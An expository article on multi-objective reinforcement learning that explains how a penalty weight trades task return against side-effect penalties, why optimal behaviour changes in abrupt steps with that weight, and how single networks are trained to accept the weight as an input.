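# Policies Conditioned on a Penalty Weight: Adjusting an Agent's Caution After Training

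## Penalty weights and agents with several objectives

A weight-conditioned policy is a single trained decision rule, usually a neural network, that takes as an input a number setting how much one objective counts against another. Typically one objective is to complete a task and the other is to avoid side effects, running costs or risk, so the number sets how cautious the system is. An operator can change it after training and ideally get more careful or bolder behaviour from the same network. The technique belongs to multi-objective reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents pursuing several goals at once. It is relevant to AI safety because of an older problem: designers who penalise an agent for doing damage usually have to choose the size of the penalty before they have seen what the agent does.

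### States, actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything that affects what happens next. For a cleaning robot, the state might include the positions of the robot and the furniture, and whether a vase is still whole. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called a reward. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or more often into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

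Reward over time is usually defined as the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and favours policies that reach the goal sooner. Because both the environment and the policy can be random, researchers compare policies by their expected return, which they call the policy's value.

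*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. One remedy the paper discusses is an "impact regularizer", a general penalty on any change to the environment.

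### Task return minus λ times penalty

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) contains an early mathematical statement of the idea. It considers very powerful systems with simple goals, such as making paperclips, and gives them the utility function U = u − μR, where u measures success at the goal, R measures how far the world differs from what it would have been if nobody had managed to switch the system on, and μ is a scaling factor. The paper puts an upper bound on u but none on R, so that no amount of success could outweigh unlimited impact.

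Later work in reinforcement learning kept the shape of the formula and changed the letters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β times a deviation from a baseline state at every step, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, subtract λ times a scaled penalty. The multiplier is the same thing in each case, a penalty weight, and the objective is

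task return − λ × penalty,

with a larger λ making for a more cautious agent.

The penalty can measure different things. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises the average loss in how easily the agent could reach each possible state, compared with a baseline such as having done nothing. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, penalises any increase or decrease in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, again compared with doing nothing. The same formula also works for penalties unrelated to impact, such as energy use, motor wear or time spent above a speed limit.

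Suppose the box-moving robot can choose among three policies: take the short route and break the vase, take the long route and disturb a rug, or stand still. The returns and penalties below are invented to illustrate the effect of λ.

| Policy | Task return | Penalty | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | −40 |
| Long way | 8 | 1 | 7.9 | 7 | −2 |
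| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase when λ = 0.1, walks around it when λ = 1, and does nothing when λ = 10. Solving for the breakpoints, where its behavior changes, gives λ = 0.5 and λ = 8 for this small problem.

### Why λ is hard to choose in advance

In the toy case the designer can read the right range for λ off a table, but a real designer has no such table, and the range depends on quantities that are hard to know beforehand. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the balance with two tasks. An agent crossing a room should go round the vase, while an agent making an omelette should break the eggs, although breaking either is irreversible. The weighted penalty must therefore outweigh the small gain from a shorter walk but not the large gain from a finished omelette, so λ must be above the ratio of gain to penalty for the vase and below that ratio for the eggs.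 If a harmful shortcut has a higher ratio than the job itself, no single λ can deter the shortcut and still let the agent do the job.

The right λ also depends on the penalty's units. If the designer measures the penalty on a scale ten times as large, λ must be a tenth as large. Turner and colleagues corrected for scale by dividing their penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. In their small grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and with it every auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty for finishing is 1. The task reward is also 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing and never reaches the goal if λ is above 1. In one of the worlds, small values of λ brought the side effects back. They chose 0.67 as a default. These results depend on a known task reward of 1 and a penalty normalised to match it.

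An operator can start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues thought this might reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not conservative enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered the same procedure and did not trust it. They wrote that an operator might lower λ for a million steps while the agent does nothing, then skip the safe range and reach the dangerous one on the next step. They also doubted that a safe range always exists. If a powerful system did anything at all, the news could spread and change policy or research, and in that case the system could only do nothing or have a large impact.

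In a later review, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) noted that the procedure assumes a smooth transition from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective", with a usable range in between. They added that even if this range exists, the agent may foresee long-term effects that the people watching it do not, so the operator could leave the safe range without noticing.

An algorithm could choose λ instead. In constrained reinforcement learning, the user sets a limit on total cost, and training searches for the λ that respects it. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this approach to agents that learn from a fixed log of past behaviour. They report that older methods of this kind are unstable, and either oscillate or end in policies so conservative that they earn almost no reward. Their method tries a handful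 of fixed λ values and learns which to favour, and as few as two values gave strong results on standard tests. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, adjust λ after deployment, raising it when an episode exceeds the limit and lowering it when an episode stays below it. These methods help when the user can name a sensible limit, such as the number of seconds an agent may spend above a certain speed. A limit on lost reachability, averaged over every possible state, is much harder to set.

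### Keeping reward and penalty apart

Using λ to merge reward and penalty into one number discards information, because the agent learns only the total. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting routine for a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The engineer assigns a large penalty to floods, a smaller one to unmet irrigation and a reward to power, trains the agent, looks at what it does, changes the numbers and trains again. They call this process semi-blind because the engineer sees only the few combinations tried and may stop at an acceptable policy that is far from the best one. Choosing the weights is hard because outcomes are not proportional to them. For example, doubling the reward for power need not double the power generated. Merging also makes mistakes hard to diagnose. If a robot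 with one merged objective destroys a vase, the only explanation available is that swerving would have lowered the objective's value by 3.451. With separate objectives, the explanation could be that swerving would have saved the vase but carried a 0.5% higher chance of bumping into the family dog.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning therefore keeps the rewards at each step in a vector, with one entry per objective, and each policy has a vector of expected returns. For a task and a penalty, the return vector has two entries, the task return and the negated penalty, so higher is better in both. In the toy case, the long way round becomes (8, −1) and the short way becomes (10, −5).

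To choose among vectors someone has to say how much each entry matters. A weight vector w does so with one non-negative weight per objective, the weights summing to 1. Multiplying each return by its weight and adding up gives the scalarised value, a single number by which to rank policies. The two notations are interchangeable for any finite λ. Dividing "task return − λ × penalty" by 1 + λ changes every policy's score by the same positive factor and so leaves their order alone, and what remains is a weighted sum with

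w = (1/(1+λ), λ/(1+λ)).

In the other direction, λ is the penalty's weight divided by the task's.

| λ | Weight on task | Weight on penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 |

At λ = 3 the long way scores 8/4 − 3/4 = 1.25 and the short way 10/4 − 15/4 = −1.25, a quarter of the 5 and −5 that the original formula gives. Even with equal weights, the reward and penalty may not have equal influence, because their influence also depends on their units. All values of λ from 1 upwards fit into half the range of w, and raising λ from 9 to 99 raises the penalty's weight only from 0.9 to 0.99. Settings spaced evenly on one scale therefore bunch up on the other, which matters when someone picks a few to test.

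At the end of the scale, w = (0, 1), the task has no weight, and no finite λ corresponds to this setting. *RLVP* (2026), on training with penalties that a program can verify, includes such a run, with the penalty but no reward for the outcome. Every repetition ended with zero success at the task, a result the paper calls the "inaction trap".

Some policies are poor choices whatever the weights. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. For example, if the robot could also take the long way slowly, for a return of 7 and a penalty of 2, the ordinary long way would dominate that policy, since it has a higher return and a lower penalty. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, or the set of their returns. On the front, improving one objective means giving up some of another. The short way, the long way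 and standing still are all on it.

A policy can be on the front without being the best choice at any weight. For example, a hurried detour with return 8.5 and penalty 3 would be on the front because nothing dominates it. But it outscores the long way only when λ is below 0.25 and the short way only when λ is above 0.75, so it never comes first. More generally, a weighted sum cannot select solutions where the front curves inwards. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, but use linear weights because the algorithms are simple and people can interpret the numbers.

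### Three ways to offer several levels of caution

An operator who wants more than one level of caution can retrain the agent with a different penalty weight for each. Every policy is then trained for exactly the weight the operator wants, but each new weight requires another training run.

The developer can also do the training runs in advance, building a library of specialist policies, one per weight, for the operator to switch among. CAPS, an earlier method by Chemingui and others, similarly chooses among pre-trained policies according to the cost budget in force. The library's owner can test every policy before use, but has only as many settings as there are policies. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also point out that the best policies for two similar weights often have much in common, so training them separately means learning nearly the same behaviour twice.

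Feeding the weight to one network avoids the duplication. During training, the algorithm typically draws a new weight vector for each episode, gives it to the network as input along with the state, and uses the same weights to score the network's actions. After training, the operator chooses the weights and can change them partway through an episode. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026), one network of this kind controls traffic signals. *PCHC* (2026) applies the method to a humanoid robot, with a separate task term that stays in the training signal regardless of the preference. For a language model, the weights can go into the prompt. MAESTRO, a system from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), begins its instructions with phrases such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

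A network conditioned on a penalty weight will accept any weight, but the weight may not change its behaviour. De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that an agent can ignore its weights and still do well on the field's standard measures. Even if the network does respond, an operator will eventually choose a weight at which nobody has measured the trained policy's behaviour, though training may have sampled weights close by. Can the operator trust what the network does there? And if a small change in λ can produce a large change in behaviour or impact, does conditioning one network on the weight make that change gradual, or does an abrupt jump remain between two settings that looked safe?

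## How the best policy changes with the penalty weight

An agent's behaviour can change abruptly with λ even when there is no neural network and nothing has gone wrong in training. If we know exactly how the environment works and can compute the best policy for every λ, we can use simple algebra to work out how that policy changes with λ. This gives a baseline for judging trained networks.

Take the box-moving robot again, with new numbers and with impact as the penalty. It has three plans.

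| Plan | Task return | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, through the vase | 10 | 8 | 10 − 8λ |
| B, a detour | 7 | 2 | 7 − 2λ |
| C, do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plans A and B tie when 10 − 8λ = 7 − 2λ, which gives λ = 0.5. Plans B and C tie when 7 − 2λ = 0, which gives λ = 3.5. The robot therefore goes through the vase when λ is below 0.5, takes the detour between 0.5 and 3.5, and does nothing above 3.5. Its impact drops from 8 to 2 at the first threshold and to 0 at the second. Raising λ from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore removes three quarters of the impact, and raising it further has no effect until λ passes 3.5.

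Each breakpoint is the return lost by switching plans divided by the impact avoided. Switching from A to B loses 3 units of return and avoids 6 of impact, so the breakpoint is 0.5. Switching from B to C loses 7 and avoids 2, so the breakpoint is 3.5. λ is therefore the most return the designer will give up to avoid one unit of impact. Plans A and C both score 0 at λ = 1.25, but B scores 4.5 there, so this tie doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

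### The best score is convex and piecewise linear

Plotted against λ, the score of any one plan is a straight line. It starts at the plan's task return when λ = 0 and slopes down at a rate equal to the plan's impact. The best score at each λ is the highest of these lines. In general,

V(λ) = max over policies π of [R(π) − λP(π)],

where R(π) is the policy's expected task return and P(π) its expected total penalty.

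A maximum of straight lines is convex, meaning that between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the line segment joining them. The policy that is best at the weight halfway between two others has a score equal to V there. That score is the average of the policy's scores at the two ends, each of which is at most V at that end. So V at the midpoint is at most the average of V at the ends. The same argument works for any other weight between the two, using the corresponding weighted average.

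For a fixed λ, subtracting λ times the penalty from the reward at every step leaves an ordinary problem with a single reward. If such a problem has finitely many states and actions, at least one of its best policies is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. With k actions in each of n states there are kⁿ deterministic policies, or about a million for four actions and ten states. V is therefore the highest of finitely many lines, which makes it piecewise linear with finitely many breakpoints. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) sets out this argument for weight vectors. In terms of those weights, the robot's breakpoints fall where the penalty's weight is 1/3 and 7/9.

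Khairy, Balaprakash and Cai (2020), in *A Gradient-Aware Search Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a different proof to show that the best value is convex and piecewise linear in λ when the objective is reward minus λ times cost. The value of a state is the maximum, over all actions, of the immediate reward minus λ times the immediate cost, plus the discounted value of the next state. Expanding this equation step by step gives nested maxima of straight lines in λ, and sums and maxima of convex piecewise linear functions are also convex and piecewise linear. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that the best value has the same property in the weights when there are more than two objectives.

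The best score changes slope at the breakpoints but does not jump. Between λ = 0.49 and λ = 0.51 it falls only from 6.08 to 5.98. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) show that, for agents judged by long-run averages, raising λ lowers the best score by at most the increase in λ times the penalty incurred at λ = 0. For the robot, this limit is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. Impact has no such limit and falls by 6 over the same interval. A developer who plots only the scalarised score will therefore see almost no change in its value at the weight where the robot stops breaking the vase. The slope does change there, from −8 to −2, because between breakpoints it equals minus the impact of the best plan.

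### The optimal penalty never rises with λ

In the example, impact only ever falls as λ rises. This holds for any set of policies, and the proof takes two inequalities. Let λ₁ be smaller than λ₂. Let π₁ be a best policy at λ₁, with return R₁ and penalty P₁, and let π₂ be a best policy at λ₂, with return R₂ and penalty P₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

R₁ − λ₁P₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁P₂

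R₂ − λ₂P₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂P₁

Adding the two cancels the returns and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(P₁ − P₂) ≥ 0.

Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, P₂ cannot be larger than P₁. The first inequality then shows that R₂ cannot be larger than R₁, so raising the penalty weight never increases the best policy's task return. Beutler and Ross proved in 1985 that the best score, the return and the cost all fall or stay level as the multiplier rises. They were considering computer and communication networks, where a system handles so many jobs that its long-run average matters more than a discounted sum.

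The two inequalities also imply that, if the penalties differ, the return lost per unit of penalty avoided must lie between λ₁ and λ₂. For instance, when λ rises from 0.3 to 5, the robot switches from plan A to plan C. It loses 10 units of return and avoids 8 units of impact, a ratio of 1.25.

For an exactly optimal agent, monotonicity means that the impact at any weight between two measured weights lies between the two measurements. If the impact is 2 at both λ = 1 and λ = 3, it is 2 everywhere in between. If it is 8 at λ = 0.4 and 2 at λ = 0.6, the operator knows only that it falls somewhere in that interval, in one jump or several. The impact above the highest measured weight cannot exceed the measurement there, but the measurements set no upper limit on the impact below the lowest measured weight. An operator who has tried only weights of 1 and above has never seen an impact greater than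 2, and has no warning that it rises to 8 below 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein distrusted the procedure of lowering λ from a very high setting until the agent does something useful. Each step of that procedure moves to a weight where earlier measurements set no upper limit on the impact.

The proof assumes that both policies are exactly optimal, which trained networks rarely are. If each policy can fall short of the best score by up to ε, the same addition gives

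P₂ ≤ P₁ + 2ε/(λ₂ − λ₁).

With ε = 0.05 and weights 0.1 apart, the penalty at the more cautious setting could be 1 unit higher. The guarantee is weakest for weights that are close together.

Monotonicity also applies only to the expected total of whatever the penalty measures. Suppose all of plan B's impact comes from disturbing a rug that plan A leaves alone. Raising λ past 0.5 then saves the vase but disturbs the rug, so one type of harm increases even though the total falls. Likewise, the worst possible outcome can get worse even when the average penalty falls.

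### Trade-offs that no weight selects

In a fourth plan, D, the robot squeezes past the vase and knocks a few things off a shelf, for a return of 8 and an impact of 5. Like the hurried detour in the earlier example, D is on the Pareto front of single plans but never has the best score, because it beats A only when λ is above 2/3 and B only when λ is below 1/3. It comes closest at λ = 0.5, where it scores 5.5 and A and B both score 6.

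A trade-off on the Pareto front is called supported if it has the best score at some weight, and unsupported otherwise. Plans A, B and C are supported and D is not. On a graph of return against impact, an unsupported plan lies below the straight line between its supported neighbours. The line from B to A passes through a return of 8.5 at D's impact of 5, but D's return is only 8. If D's return were 9, it would be above the line and would have the best score between λ = 1/3 and λ = 2/3.

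Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that this limitation disappears if policies may act at random, because every Pareto-optimal policy is then among the best for some weight. In the vase example, the robot could toss a fair coin before each run and follow A on heads and B on tails. Its expected impact would be 5 and its expected return 8.5, which is better than D, so D is no longer on the Pareto front. Changing the coin's bias gives any point on the line from B to A. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, describe the achievable returns in finite problems as a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces) with deterministic policies at its corners. With two objectives, the front is a chain of straight segments joining neighbouring corners.

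According to the survey, only neighbouring policies are worth mixing. Choosing between A and C with a fair coin gives an expected impact of 4 and an expected return of 5. Following A a third of the time and B otherwise gives the same expected impact but an expected return of 8.

A mixture and a single plan with similar averages can still differ greatly in practice. The robot with the fair coin breaks the vase in half of its runs and never has an impact of 5, whereas D has an impact of 5 every time. If any impact above 6 did irreparable damage, D could be the better choice despite its lower expected return, and no value of λ would select it. People may also object to the randomness. The survey's example is clinical treatment, where flipping a coin to decide what a patient receives may be inappropriate. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) raises the same concern about websites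 and self-driving cars. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the choices reproducible, but someone would still have to explain those choices and take responsibility for them.

A policy can also mix actions without randomizing, by alternating between them. The survey adapts an example with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action, the compromise, returns (10, 10), while alternating between the first two returns about (15.8, 14.2). Here too, the compromise is unsupported, and a mixture of the extremes beats it on both objectives.

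### Ties at a breakpoint

At λ = 0.5, plans A and B both score 6, as does every mixture of them, so an optimal policy can have any expected impact from 2 to 8. For this reason, Beutler and Ross treat return and cost as quantities that can take several values at one multiplier. Monotonicity still holds, because the proof compares different weights and works however the agent breaks ties. But at λ = 0.5, the robot's caution depends on an arbitrary detail, such as which plan the software lists first, and not on the weight alone.

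Qiu and colleagues note that all the points on a straight edge of the front share the same weight. That weight makes every mixture on the edge optimal, so setting it doesn't determine which mixture the agent uses. In their example, two actions give rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, each action and every mixture of the two scores 0.5. With any other weights, always taking one of the two actions scores highest.

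This problem arises in practice when a designer wants a specific average. Suppose the robot's average impact must not exceed 5. The method of Khairy and colleagues looks for the λ that minimises V(λ) + 5λ. It could start from λ = 0, where A is best, and λ = 5, where C is best. With 5λ added, their lines are 10 − 3λ and 5λ, which cross at λ = 1.25. The best plan there is B, whose line, 7 + 3λ, crosses A's at λ = 0.5. No plan scores higher at that point, so the search stops, with a minimum of 8.5. This is the return of the fair coin between A and B, the best the robot can do within the limit. The search has found the right λ and return, but not the policy that achieves that return. An agent that maximises its score at λ = 0.5 may choose A, which breaks the limit, or B, which returns 1.5 less than the coin.

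*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* traces this to the mistake of assuming that any policy that is best at the right multiplier also solves the constrained problem. The best policy under a constraint is one of the best policies at that multiplier, but if it has to randomise, infinitely many policies tie with it, including deterministic ones that don't solve the constrained problem. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

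Park and colleagues find the same ambiguity when the aim is to maximize the worse of two returns. They use the survey's one-state example, where the best policy takes the first two actions equally often. The best weights are equal, but with them the computed policy may take only one of these actions forever, which earns nothing for the other objective. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted combination of rewards induces the desired policy. It addresses this by making the multipliers part of the state the agent observes.

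An operator is unlikely to set λ to exactly 0.5, but the tie there also matters at nearby weights. Plan A's score exceeds plan B's by 6 × (0.5 − λ), which is only 0.06 at λ = 0.49. An agent that misjudges the difference between the two scores by 0.3 will switch plans at λ = 0.45 or 0.55 instead, and the full drop of 6 will occur there. For weight-conditioned policies, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, connect ties under linear weights to sudden switching between preferences. They add that methods using such weights tend to concentrate on the corners of the front. Objectives that reward randomness or combine the returns nonlinearly can have a unique best policy at each weight.

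### Many small steps or one large one

Between the boldest setting and the most cautious, impact falls by a fixed total, in steps that occur at the breakpoints. In the vase example, it falls by 8, in steps of 6 and 2. If many supported plans had impacts between 0 and 8, each step would be small and impact would appear to fall gradually.

Whether intermediate plans are supported depends on how return grows with impact. In a version of the example with a scuffed floor instead of the vase, the robot has nine speeds, with whole-number impacts from 0 to 8. The first unit of impact adds 2.3 to the return, and each further unit adds 0.3 less than the one before, so the eighth adds 0.2 and the total is 10. Every speed is supported. As λ rises, the robot slows by one setting at λ = 0.2, again at 0.5 and 0.8, and so on until it stops at 2.3. Finer speed control would make the steps smaller.

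If the order is reversed, the first unit of impact adds only 0.2 to the return and the eighth adds 2.3. This could happen if most of the return depended on arriving before a deadline. The slowest and fastest of the nine speeds have the same returns as before, but the seven in between are now unsupported. The robot runs at full speed until λ reaches 1.25 and then stops, so its impact jumps from 8 to 0. Adding more speeds along the same curve would not remove the jump.

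A large jump therefore remains when there is no intermediate option, as with a vase that either breaks or stays whole, or when the intermediate plans give too little return for their impact, as D does. Rescaling λ, or replacing it with a weight vector, moves the breakpoints but doesn't change the size of the jumps.

The size of a jump is also a poor guide to how much the policy has changed. Li and colleagues prove that the policies at neighbouring corners of the front almost surely differ in the action taken in a single state. The result assumes that the agent may start in any state, and "almost surely" allows for exceptions caused by exact coincidences in the rewards or probabilities. The one changed action might make the agent move slightly more slowly on one stretch of floor, or turn left instead of right at the fork that leads to the vase.

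Averaging over many situations can make large jumps look smooth. Suppose the robot starts each run in one of 100 rooms, chosen at random. Every room has a vase and a detour, but taking the detour lowers return by 0.06 units in the first room, 0.12 in the second and so on up to 6 in the last. Avoiding the vase still lowers impact by 6 units, so the rooms have breakpoints at λ = 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. At each breakpoint the robot changes its route in one room, and its average impact falls by 0.06. A graph of average impact would slope down almost evenly from 8 to 2, even though in each room the robot switches from breaking the vase to walking around it at a single value of λ.

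## Training one network for every weight

A library of specialist policies can grow while the agent is in use, as in Natarajan and Tadepalli's *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (2005). When the weights change, their agent starts from the stored policy that scores best at the new weights, trains it further, and stores the result if it has improved enough. The approach relies on a few policies covering infinitely many weights, which is plausible because each supported policy is best over a range of weights.

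A library becomes unwieldy when it has to hold many supported policies. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) includes a test problem in which every leaf of a binary tree has a reward vector and is the best choice for some weights. A library for a tree seven levels deep needs 128 policies, and each further level doubles the number.

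A single network can share what it learns across weights. In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues gave a value network the agent's goal as a second input beside the state, so what it learned about reaching one place helped it estimate the value of heading for a nearby one. Replacing the goal with a weight vector gives a weight-conditioned network, which Abels, Roijers and colleagues built in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An older method, multi-objective fitted Q-iteration, already took the weights as an input, but Yang and colleagues note that it cannot handle large state spaces such as video frames.

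### The training loop

Most weight-conditioned methods follow roughly the same loop:

1. At the start of an episode, draw a weight vector w at random.
2. At each step, give the network the state and w, and take the action it favours, with some random exploration.
3. Store the state, the action, the reward on each objective, the next state and w.
4. Use the stored steps to improve a separate estimate of future return for each objective.
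5. Combine the estimates using w, and adjust the policy towards actions with a higher combined value in that state at that w.

Each estimate in step 4 concerns a single objective, but it still needs w as an input because w affects what the robot does next. For example, the impact that follows from driving up to the vase is 8 if the robot then drives through it and 2 if it takes the detour.

In *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, O'Callaghan and Mannion use a simpler version that combines the rewards before learning, so their network predicts one number per action. Two wolves hunt a prey on a 16 × 16 grid, with separate rewards for catching it alone and catching it as a pack. After 80,000 training episodes, changing the reward weights shifts the wolves between competing and cooperating without retraining.

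The distribution used in step 1 determines which weights the network trains on. The wolves' weight on solo captures took only five values, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.97, so training never sampled the values in between. Sampling the whole range can still leave extreme weights rare. If the penalty's share of w is uniform between 0 and 1, λ exceeds 9 in 10% of episodes and 99 in 1%. Extreme weights become rarer with more objectives. With five objectives and uniform sampling, a given weight exceeds 0.9 about once in 10,000 draws. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a distribution that favours the extremes, which raises this to about once in 260.

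### Why the weight has to be an input

If a developer includes λ in the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, but not in the network's input, the trained network's output depends only on the state. Changing λ in the configuration file afterwards has no effect until someone retrains the network.

Varying λ during training does not help unless the network receives λ as an input. Suppose half of the training updates use λ = 0.2 and half use λ = 1. Because the objective is linear in λ and a network without that input must behave the same way in both cases, the updates average out to those for λ = 0.6. At that weight the detour scores 5.8 and the route through the vase scores 5.2, so the robot always takes the detour. If the network receives λ, the robot can go through the vase at λ = 0.2, where that route scores 8.4 and the detour scores 6.6, and take the detour at λ = 1.

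*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for conditioning image generators, where a user can choose how to balance following an edit instruction against preserving the original picture. Training also penalises drift from the original model, but with a fixed coefficient, so a user can adjust that balance after training but not the strength of the penalty.

### Weighted advantages

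*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi et al., 2025) trains simulated characters and a two-legged robot to imitate recorded human motion, using a multi-objective version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training robots in simulation. PPO updates the policy using each action's advantage, which is the action's return minus the policy's average return from the same state. It makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and it limits how far a single update can change the probabilities.

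The multi-objective version estimates an advantage for each objective and combines them:

A_w(s, a) = w₁A₁(s, a) + w₂A₂(s, a) + … + w_mA_m(s, a).

Leaving aside PPO's limit on step size, the update follows the average of

A_w(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, w),

where ∇ log π(a | s, w) is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make action a more likely in state s at weights w.

For a task and a penalty, the combined advantage is (A_task − λA_penalty)/(1 + λ), where A_penalty is how much more penalty the action incurs than average. Suppose a shortcut earns 2 more than average and incurs 3 more penalty. At λ = 0.5, its combined advantage is about 0.33, so PPO makes the shortcut more likely at that input. At λ = 1, the advantage is −0.5, so PPO makes it less likely. Both updates change the same parameters, so each also affects behaviour at other values of λ. This allows the network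 to generalise, but it can make behaviour change gradually with λ where an exactly optimal agent would switch abruptly.

Implementations differ in when they normalise advantages, and this affects what λ means. Alegre and colleagues combine the advantages first and then rescale the result, which preserves the trade-off λ sets between objectives. The humanoid method *PCHC* instead normalises each objective's advantages before weighting them. If the penalty's advantages vary ten times as much as the task's, normalising them separately makes λ = 1 act like λ = 0.1. This moves the breakpoints, which can keep moving during training as the spreads change. PCHC also has a task term that the weights do not affect, which helps prevent the agent from learning to do nothing, as it could if trained on a penalty alone.

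### Borrowing between weights

Yang and colleagues build on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. It does so by moving each estimate towards a target, namely the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In a weight-conditioned version, Q(s, a, w) is a vector with one entry per objective, and the ordinary target is

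y = r + γQ(s′, a\*, w),

where s′ is the next state and a\* is the action that maximises w·Q(s′, a, w), the scalarised value at w.

This update compares only the network's estimates for w itself. Suppose that at λ = 1 the network has so far learned only to stand still, with return vector (0, 0), but at λ = 3 it has learned to take the detour, with return vector (7, −2). The detour would score 5 at λ = 1, but the ordinary update leaves it out of the comparison there, so the agent may have to discover it again.

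The envelope update searches over weights as well as actions:

y = r + γQ(s′, a\*, w\*),

where a\* and w\* together maximise w·Q(s′, a, w′) over all actions a and all weights w′. The current weight w still does the scoring, but the candidates can come from anywhere. In the example, the update at λ = 1 finds the detour among the estimates for λ = 3 and uses (7, −2) in its target. Generalised policy improvement makes a similar comparison among several policies when the agent chooses an action.

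Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update converges, because each round multiplies the largest error in scalarised value by at most γ. The proof measures error only in scalarised value, so it treats two return vectors that tie at a breakpoint as equal and does not determine which of the tied policies the agent ends up with. In practice, a neural network approximates Q, and the search covers only the weights sampled for that update.

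The breakpoints also make training harder. The best returns form many separate points, and Yang and colleagues found that this makes the loss uneven and hard to minimise directly. So they start with the squared error on the whole return vector and gradually shift to the error in its scalarised value, which pulls the estimates towards better scores.

They compared this method with a conditioned network that uses the ordinary update, training each five times. On a fruit tree with 64 leaves, the average relative shortfall from the best possible score was 0.6% with the envelope update and 1.6% without it. Both methods did worse on a tree with 128 leaves. In the video game Super Mario Bros., with five objectives and random weights, the average score was 321 with the envelope update and 163 without it, with large standard deviations of 147 and 78 respectively. The two methods performed almost equally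 on a simpler task with ten treasures.

In a restaurant-booking dialogue system, success rose as the weight on success increased. But each point on the published curve averages about 500 dialogues with weights within roughly 0.05 of the stated value. A sudden change at one weight would therefore appear on the curve as a slope about 0.1 wide.

*PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2023) later extended conditioned networks to continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. When choosing the next action for its training target, the method multiplies the scalarised value by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the vector of estimated returns. This favours outcomes whose balance between objectives is similar to the one the operator asked for.

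### Learning from data collected at another weight

Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about one policy from data that another policy collected. The stored data list each objective's reward separately, so the algorithm can take an old step, apply new weights and recompute that step's score. Yang and colleagues do this with several weights for every step they replay. AMOR uses PPO, which needs fresh data from roughly the policy it is improving, so AMOR has to act at many different weights during training.

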